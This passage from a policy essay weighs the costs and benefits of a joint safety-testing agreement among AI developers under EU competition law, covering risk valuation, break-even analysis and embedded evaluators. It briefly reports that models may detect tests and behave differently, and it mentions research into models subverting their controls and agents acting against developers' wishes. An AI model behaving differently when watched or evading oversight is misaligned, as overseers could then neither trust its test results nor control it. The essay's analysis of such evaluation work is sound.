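The results for cars were mixed. The usual question, what people would pay for a given cut, again produced no statistically significant difference. There was a significant difference when the researchers instead named a price and estimated how large the cut would have to be before people thought it worth paying.

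Hammitt and Graham also tried to make the probabilities easier to picture by comparing them with minutes in a year, so that a risk of 20 in 100,000 corresponds to 105 minutes. The comparison helped only modestly, and it would probably help the developers even less, because a cut of 1 in 22.5 million corresponds to 1.4 seconds of a year.

Respondents may have had good reason to offer more than €0.18, since they may care about other people's lives as well as their own. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. They calculate that if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, their government could justifiably spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges that would help humanity recover from a catastrophe. They also acknowledge the objection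 that most of us care about what others pay as well as what they gain, and that counting both concerns makes them cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations will not pay for the refuges. The five developers cannot give that answer, because the Europeans their agreement protects include the customers who have to wait.

A developer who wants to rely on a survey should ask half the respondents what they would pay to cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 in 10,000, and the other half what they would pay to cut it by 20 in 10,000. If both groups offer about €5, the survey has measured approval of safety rather than the value of either risk reduction, and an authority should not multiply the answer by the EU's 450 million people.

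The same problem affects the formula to some extent. According to Shulman and Thornley, European agencies tend to derive the value of a statistical life from surveys, while American ones rely mainly on wages. If people offer €40 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 and also €40 to cut it by 1 in 10,000, the first answer gives a value of €4 million and the second €400,000. Somewhat reassuringly, the OECD found that the choice between surveys and observed behaviour did not significantly influence the results.

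### When the losses are extreme

The value of a statistical life applies to small risks to each person. Someone without €4 million could not pay that much to avoid certain death, and the EU could not pay €4 million for each of its residents, a total of about a hundred times its yearly output. The five developers' example avoids this problem because each resident's share is only €0.18. The method becomes unreliable for large risks of everyone dying.

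Some analysts have also lowered the value of a life for very small risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, criticises the American judge Richard Posner for valuing each life at only $50,000 on the ground that the risk was so tiny. The article uses a standard $5 million instead, which puts the loss of six billion people at $30 quadrillion, not counting future lives. For the developers, €50,000 per life would shrink the yearly benefit from €80 million to €1 million. The article has the better argument, and the survey evidence doesn't support a discount for tiny risks either. People who offer the same sum to avoid a smaller risk are implicitly putting a higher value on each life.

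But a constant value per life lets very unlikely events dominate the total. At €4 million a life, the price cartel that claimed a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of saving everyone in the EU could put its benefit at €18 billion a year.

The economist Martin Weitzman described an extreme case of this problem in 2009, in work on climate change. He showed that the expected benefit of insuring against catastrophe is infinite under two assumptions, a result known as his "dismal theorem". The first assumption is that the value of an extra euro rises without limit as people get poorer. The second is that the probability of ever larger losses falls only slowly, because scientists have limited data.

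As a simplified example, suppose that an extra euro becomes four times as valuable each time income halves, which is a common assumption. Suppose also that income has a 10% chance of falling to half of today's level, a 5% chance of falling to a quarter, a 2.5% chance of falling to an eighth, and so on. Multiplying each chance by the value of an extra euro gives 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and so on, so each worse outcome adds more than the last and the sum grows without limit. If the chances instead fall faster, to 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, the terms are 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on, and the sum approaches about 0.67. The total therefore depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink for disasters that nobody has ever observed.

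William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that Weitzman's assumptions would have societies pay unlimited amounts to avoid an infinitesimal chance of ruin, which they plainly don't. Robert Pindyck pointed out that this amount becomes finite if there is a ceiling on how valuable an extra euro can become, and that catastrophes whose probability falls faster as their severity rises can then justify just as much spending. Weitzman saw that an analyst would need such a ceiling, but the result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets it.

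The developers would gain little from citing the theorem, because a claim of infinite benefit is open to the same objections as the price cartel's claim. They also don't need it for their example. A million European deaths would amount to about 0.2% of the population, and ordinary arithmetic is enough to value that loss.

Timing also affects the value of the benefit. Customers start waiting as soon as the agreement begins, while the protection builds up gradually as safer models replace the old ones. A benefit of €80 million that arrives in ten years is worth about €60 million today at a discount rate of 3% a year, and €41 million at 7%. The OECD recommends raising the value of a statistical life in line with income before discounting. With income growth of 2% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the €80 million is worth €73 million today. The discount rate makes little difference over a few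 years, but it can determine the result over a century, when the value of a benefit shrinks by a factor of about 19 at 3% and nearly 870 at 7%.

### What economists would spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. He assumes that there is a one-off 1% risk within ten years, that spending could remove up to half of it, and that spending a whole year's national income would remove half of the removable risk. He values a life at $10 million. On these assumptions, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of its income every year for the decade. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of their income in lost economic activity during Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

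Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of income, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, because the risk was low or spending did too little to reduce it. None of these results includes any value for future generations.

The weakest input is the effectiveness of the spending, since nobody has measured how much safety a given sum buys. In Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's income would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10), and what people would pay to remove that risk, as a fraction of a year's income (0.6). The product is 3, but if spending were one-fifth as effective, it would be 0.6 and society should spend nothing. According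 to Gilson (2026), Jones says he can't give the exact right number.

Other economists' answers differ greatly. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction through AI, even on the most optimistic experts' estimates of the risk. But they assume that the money removes the risk completely. They also calculate that society should develop transformative AI only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. In slides from November 2025, Jones finds that people with little aversion to risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for fast growth. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, or perhaps 25% if AI also halved death rates.

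*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that this kind of work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people without considering whether it would have reason to. The objection hardly affects the five developers, because their tests concern people who already want to cause harm.

The developers also can't borrow Jones's headline conclusion that society should spend 8% of its income, because it concerns a risk to each person thousands of times greater than the one in their example. In his model, each person has a 1% chance of dying within ten years, and spending stops being worthwhile when that chance falls to about a third of 1%. In the example of 100,000 deaths, with a yearly risk of disaster of 10 in 10,000, each European's chance of dying over ten years is about 2 in a million.

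Shulman and Thornley come closer to a calculation an authority might recognise. Using published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disaster, they put the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at about 1.85% per decade. They then propose a set of American measures, mostly for biosecurity, that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% for ten years, that is $646 billion, well above the cost.

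Their assumptions are mostly cautious. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. They also estimate that about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so they reject the view that only concern for the distant future can justify spending to prevent catastrophes. They say that arguments resting on trillions of future people would require sacrifices that voters would never accept. Developers should also base their case on people alive today, because an authority applying Article 101(3) looks for benefits to customers, not to people who may be born far in the future.

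The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many possible versions of our world and claiming that the measures would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This illustrates what the number means more than it provides evidence for it. On their cautious assumptions, the measures break even if they reduce the risk by about 0.06 points, so the margin for error is not large. They are also proposing public spending, which an elected legislature can approve and later cut, whereas the five developers would impose the cost on their customers themselves.

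The developers could still argue that the formula counts only deaths, while a pandemic also closes businesses and leaves survivors ill. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion in total, based on a projection of 625,000 deaths. That is nearly $26 million per death, about three times the OECD's value of a statistical life. If a similar ratio held in the EU, the benefit of avoiding 20 expected deaths would be close to €500 million and the agreement would pass. The ratio might not hold, because the cost of lockdowns doesn't rise in proportion to deaths, but leaving out these losses would still understate the agreement's benefit.

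### Ranges and break-even points

An authority would be right to distrust a single figure such as €80 million. The developers can instead show how the result changes with each input, and how large the cut in risk must be before the agreement is worthwhile. This second calculation is a break-even analysis:

break-even cut in yearly risk = yearly loss ÷ (deaths × value of a statistical life)

With a loss of €200 million a year, the results are:

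| Deaths in the EU | Value per death | Yearly benefit of a cut of 2 in 10,000 | Break-even cut, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | €4 million | €80 million | 5 |
| 100,000 | €8 million | €160 million | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | €4 million | €800 million | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | €8 million | €1.6 billion | 0.25 |

Under this analysis, the authority only has to decide whether the agreement lowers the risk by more than the break-even figure, not by exactly how much. Some biosecurity specialists might estimate a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and others 10 in 10,000. If the break-even figure is 0.5 in 10,000, both estimates exceed it and the authority doesn't need to choose between them. If it is 5 in 10,000, the outcome depends on which estimate the authority accepts.

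The authority still has to choose which figure to compare with the break-even cut in risk. In the second row, the break-even cut is 2.5 in 10,000. Agreement A will probably exceed that, even though its expected cut is smaller. The developers should therefore report both the expected cut and the probability of reaching break-even.

This method follows standard practice. The OECD calls it good practice to test how far results depend on key assumptions, especially when the stakes are high or costs and benefits are similar in size. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who assess new EU laws, requires analysts to justify their key methodological choices and limitations. It also warns against counting the same gain twice and accepts that some important effects are hard to express in money. An authority could hardly object to developers who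 worked to the same standards.

The authority could still object to importing the rest of the manual. Analysts who assess a law add up the gains and losses of everyone in society, so a price rise that moves money from customers to producers normally cancels out. Under Article 101(3), the same price rise counts against the agreement. If the five developers charged more for their older models during the testing period, the authority would record a loss to customers, even though an economist might record no loss to society. The European Commission's 2004 guidelines also require any weighing of benefits against harm to take place within the framework of Article 101(3).

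As with the probability estimates, the developers should fix the death tolls, the value per death and the discount rate in advance, ideally from published sources. They should be most careful with the loss to customers, because it is the input they know best and an authority will notice if it looks too small. They can also reduce that loss. If they cut the average delay from three months to one and the tests still found as much, the loss would fall to about €67 million and every break-even figure in the table would fall by two-thirds. Shortening the delay may be easier than persuading an authority that the tests prevent more deaths.

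## What can be checked once the agreement is running

After the agreement starts, the five developers would have to keep proving that it qualifies for exemption. Under paragraph 44 of its 2004 guidelines, the European Commission judges an agreement on the facts at any given time, and the exemption lasts only while all four conditions hold. If the common tests stop finding anything in the second year, because engineers have learnt to pass them or because the AI Act now requires the same safeguards, the exemption ends without any decision. The agreement then becomes void, and the Commission can fine the firms for continuing it.

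The Commission makes two allowances. The first is for firms that may need time to recover money they have sunk into an agreement. If the developers built a secure laboratory for testing models against biological misuse, they could argue for keeping the agreement until they had recovered its cost, although such a laboratory would be cheap compared with what they spend on training. The second is for agreements that cannot be undone. When firms pool their research and abandon their separate projects for good, the Commission considers only the facts at the time they did so, even if later events make the agreement look worse. An agreement to abandon a line of research altogether might qualify, but the testing agreement would not, because the developers could stop testing next week.

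A year without a biological attack would be almost no evidence that the agreement works, since by the 3/*n* rule even a long record without attacks is compatible with a large yearly risk. The developers need evidence from more frequent events, such as the discovery of weaknesses in new models. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 50% chance that the joint tests are useful, meaning that they catch dangerous weaknesses the firms' own tests miss, and a 50% chance that they mostly repeat the firms' tests. It expects the joint testers to find a missed weakness in 60% of new models if the tests are useful, and in 20% if they mostly repeat the firms' tests. The developers submit ten models in the first year, and the testers find a missed weakness in five of them. That result is about 7.6 times as likely if the tests are useful, so the authority should raise its estimate that they are useful from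 50% to 88%. On the figures for Agreement A, a year without an attack would raise the estimate from 50% to only 50.01%.

The 60% and 20% figures are invented, and an authority could dispute both. The calculation also covers only the safeguards and includes no evidence about how many attackers they deter.

### Five things to count

The developers can use the Commission's four-point test for a verifiable benefit to decide what to record. Each of the first four measures below helps with at least one of those points, the fifth records the harm, and all five can be misleading.

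| Measure | What it helps to verify | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new models that fail the common tests at first, with the repairs that follow | Link between the agreement and the benefit | Engineers may learn to pass the tests without making the model safer |
| Share of attempts in which outside testers defeat the safeguards | Nature and size of the benefit | Testers improve too, so the rate can rise while safeguards get better |
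| Serious incidents per million requests | Likelihood and size | Skilled attackers may never appear in the count |
| Days from the discovery of a weakness to its repair | How and when the firms achieve the benefit | Firms may start the clock late or repair the easy cases first |
| Days by which testing delays each release | None of the four, since this is the harm | A firm can hide a delay by announcing its model later |

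The developers should include the last row, because the authority will have to weigh the benefit against the wait, and it will trust the other figures more if the developers have reported the wait honestly.

The date of each discovery is also worth recording, because the dates help show how long a delay is justified, which no forecast made before the agreement could settle. If the testers find 18 of 20 weaknesses in the first five weeks, the developers will struggle to defend a three-month delay but will have good evidence for a six-week delay. If the testers keep finding weaknesses at a steady rate until the end, the full three months look easier to justify.

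Repair times could show a gain from cooperation that the release tests miss. A trick that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on another's, so a developer that learns of it from a rival can repair its own model before anyone uses the trick there. If the average repair time fell from 40 days to 10, attackers would on average have a quarter as long to exploit a weakness. To credit the agreement with the faster repairs, the developers would have to show that the warnings came through the agreement and that they were not already exchanging such warnings before it.

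Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons to distrust tests on a finished model. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses the model internally, many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may detect that they are being tested. The first two reasons matter less for the example agreement, whose purpose is to stop customers from getting help with a pathogen. The third matters a good deal, because if a model detects a test and refuses more strictly than it would with an ordinary customer, the results will overstate its safety. All three reasons apply to an agreement against loss of control, and records kept only at release would miss the period of internal use.

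### Rules for the record

Before they collect any data, the developers should deposit their definitions of a defeated safeguard, an incident and a repair with an outside party. This mainly helps to show how likely and how large the benefit is.

An outside evaluator should then collect the raw data from each firm. Independence matters for all four points, and rivals should not learn each other's test results or planned release dates. A record that all five firms could read in full might itself restrict competition. The evaluator can give each developer its own results and publish combined figures, releasing the details of each delay only after the model is on sale. The public version should include the failures, but it can't describe the tricks that worked, since an attacker could use them. The Commission could receive those details in confidence.

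An expiry date, say after two years, helps the developers show how and when they will achieve the benefit, which is the fourth point. To renew the agreement, they would have to make their case again, with a new estimate of what the law and their own plans would deliver without it.

The developers also need a rule for ending terms that show no effect. For example, a test could lapse if it has found no weakness that the firms' own tests missed. If ten models are tested each year and the test would catch such a weakness in one model in five, the chance of it finding none is about 11% after one year and 1% after two. A two-year rule would therefore rarely end such a test by mistake. But if the test would catch a weakness in only one model in twenty, the chance of it finding none in two years is 36%. The developers might want to keep such a test if the rare weakness is very dangerous, and they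 should say so in advance.

This rule could also remove useful tests. Engineers who know that a strict test is coming may repair their models beforehand, and the testers would then find nothing because the agreement works. To distinguish this from a useless test, the developers would need internal records of what their engineers repaired and why, and some comparison with labs outside the agreement. It may still be better to lose an occasional useful test than to keep every useless one on the claim that it prompts repairs.

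The agreement should let each term lapse separately. Under the 2004 guidelines, only the parts that fail Article 101 become void if they can be separated from the rest. If the pathogen test works and a second test doesn't, the developers would want to lose only the second.

### The developers' own reports and the evaluators they let in

A developer's report about itself is the easiest evidence to obtain, but it is also easy to doubt. One recent check suggests that such a report can reach the right main conclusion and still be too reassuring. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning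 threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR had also seen a private version of the report and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated how much development was speeding up.

METR could say this only because Anthropic had given it access. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to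 check. He thought they were the right choice because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster.

The redactions need not defeat a defence under Article 101(3), because the evaluator could give the Commission the full report. The Commission routinely reads business secrets that it keeps from the public. But the developers would have to allow this in the evaluator's contract from the start. A subscriber suing for damages would also ask to see the evidence, and a national judge would have to decide how much of it the subscriber's lawyers could read.

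METR's work on these reports began before September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic wants the evaluators to be expert and independent, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from 15 October, describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

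SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, matters more for a defence based on biological risk. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. An authority would give little weight to a favourable report if the company could have suppressed an unfavourable one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. The developers would need whoever kept their record to have such publication rights.

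OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that spent four months inside the company investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. This review is a useful precedent for the five developers, who will need someone to check how well their own tests work.

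Critics think the programme falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

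The narrow scope is a serious weakness if the public wants to know whether OpenAI is safe in general. It matters less for the developers' record, which needs someone to do a specific job well. The rules on publication matter more. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions, which would be awkward for a firm that bears the burden of proof.

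The assessments that OpenAI announced concern whether models behave as their developers intend and whether monitoring would detect it if they didn't. None is about biological misuse. No evaluator at either company has been asked to compare the world with a joint agreement to the world without one. The developers could reuse the access rules but would have to commission that comparison themselves.

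### Public inspectors

Evidence from a public body should carry more weight because the body has no shares in the developers and no contract to lose. The obvious candidate in the EU is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models. Constantin notes that developers must report serious incidents to it without undue delay. Those reports would give the five developers an incident count in a form they didn't design. The AI Office is separate from the Commission's competition department, so the developers should also send the reports to that department.

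The AI Office has been weaker on testing. In May 2026 The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that European authorities still had no hands-on access to frontier models. OpenAI had offered access to one of its models, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced an offer. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these developers, including by demanding documents and evaluating models itself. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU. These powers could produce excellent evidence, but they are designed to check whether individual companies comply with the law, not to show what a voluntary agreement has added.

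The UK government's AI Security Institute had more experience. According to The Decoder, it was the only public body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly. Its reports wouldn't bind the Commission, but EU competition law doesn't require evidence to come from an EU institution. Its access also depended on the companies' consent, so a company could decline to submit the model that worried it most, as it could with private evaluators. The developers could solve that problem by promising in their agreement to submit every new model to the institute or the AI Office, if either were willing to test them all.

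### If a public body finds danger

Suppose the AI Office tested a model before the agreement began and found that it gave beginners real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The five developers would want to lead their defence with that finding, because it would support their claim that the danger exists. The evidential burden on that point would then shift to the competition authority, which would have to explain why the AI Office was wrong if it still called the danger hypothetical.

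The finding wouldn't meet the legal burden of proof. Even if the authority accepted it, the authority still wouldn't know whether the common tests would have caught the problem, whether the developer would have repaired the model anyway once the AI Office complained, or whether three months' delay was necessary. It also wouldn't know how many people would have used the help, so the finding would add little to an estimate of the yearly risk. If the AI Office could order the repair, the authority might even treat the finding as evidence that the agreement was unnecessary.

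The same finding would be evidence against the agreement if it concerned a model that had just passed the common tests, because it would show that the tests had missed something a public inspector could find.

An accusation by a public body is weaker evidence than a finding. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has yet tested that claim. It also concerns agents that act against their developers' wishes, which is a different danger from that posed by customers who want to make a pathogen. OpenAI could hardly rely on the claim in a competition case while disputing it in California.

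### Who defines the danger

Mistral, the French AI developer, and the computer scientist Kristian Kersting are among those who object that under coordinated safety rules the leading firms would define what counts as dangerous and pick the inspectors. The objection is a good one, although Mistral, as a smaller rival, has its own interest in making it. Five companies with most of the EU's sales could choose tests that they already pass. A test that costs €2 million per model would also burden a newcomer far more than it would burden them. Even if the agreement doesn't bind outsiders, a bank or a ministry may start to require the label "passed the common safety test" from every supplier.

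The recent pledges do little to answer the complaint about inspectors, since CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. The reviewers' financial ties to the companies are a further difficulty. METR takes no payment for its work but accepts free use of the companies' models, according to KSL. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group, for its work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for over $5 billion.

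Independent evidence can answer this part of the objection. The developers could pay into a common fund and let a public body appoint an evaluator that has no other business with the five companies. The public body could also keep some of the test questions secret, even from the developers. If this evaluator found that the safeguards had improved, the authority would have little reason to attribute the result to the choice of evaluator.

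The same evaluator could not say whether the developers had chosen the right risks to test. It can measure how often a model gives help with pathogens, but if the five developers chose that test because they do well on it, and left out fraud or the risks of their own internal research, the results will be accurate but still make them look too safe. The developers would have to address that complaint in how they write the tests. They could publish drafts, let Mistral and academic specialists comment and propose additions, and give reasons whenever they reject one. The record should also include how many outsiders asked to take the tests, how long they waited, what they paid and how many passed. If newcomers wait twice as long as members, that will be evidence that the agreement favours its members.

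### What the Commission asked of port operators and car makers

The two informal guidance letters that the Commission issued on 9 July 2025 are the closest thing to an official model for such a record. The Commission did not ask the firms in either case to prove a benefit. It concluded that the plans raised no concern under Article 101 if the firms observed certain limits, so it did not need to apply the four conditions for an exemption.

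APM Terminals, part of the Maersk group, requested the letter on the joint purchase of port equipment. According to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025), the Commission required the operators to remain free to buy individually, cap the volume they buy together, and exchange sensitive information only where strictly necessary. The guidance applies for five years. The car industry group, which included BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen, had to keep its share of demand for the patent licences at or below 15%, admit other firms in the industry, let patent holders refuse to negotiate with it, and limit exchanges of information in the same way.

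The five developers could copy only the rules on open membership and information. Their agreement covers most of the EU market, and its purpose is to stop members from releasing models on their own schedule, whereas the port operators had to keep that kind of freedom. To approve the agreement by letter, the Commission would have to explain why the benefit justifies the restriction, and neither of the 2025 letters is a precedent for that.

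Guidance letters are also slow to arrive. Agence Europe's *European Commission clarifies rules for licencing negotiation groups* dates the car makers' request to December 2024, and Mondaq puts the wait for each letter at about six to seven months. The text of the ports letter became public only on 3 September 2025, according to MLex's *Port operators see EU publish text of guidance on joint purchasing plan* (2025). Developers who asked about a particular model would probably have replaced it before the answer came. They would do better to ask the Commission about the agreement's design and record, including the measures, the evaluator's rights and the rule for ending a test, since those would stay the same from one model to the next.
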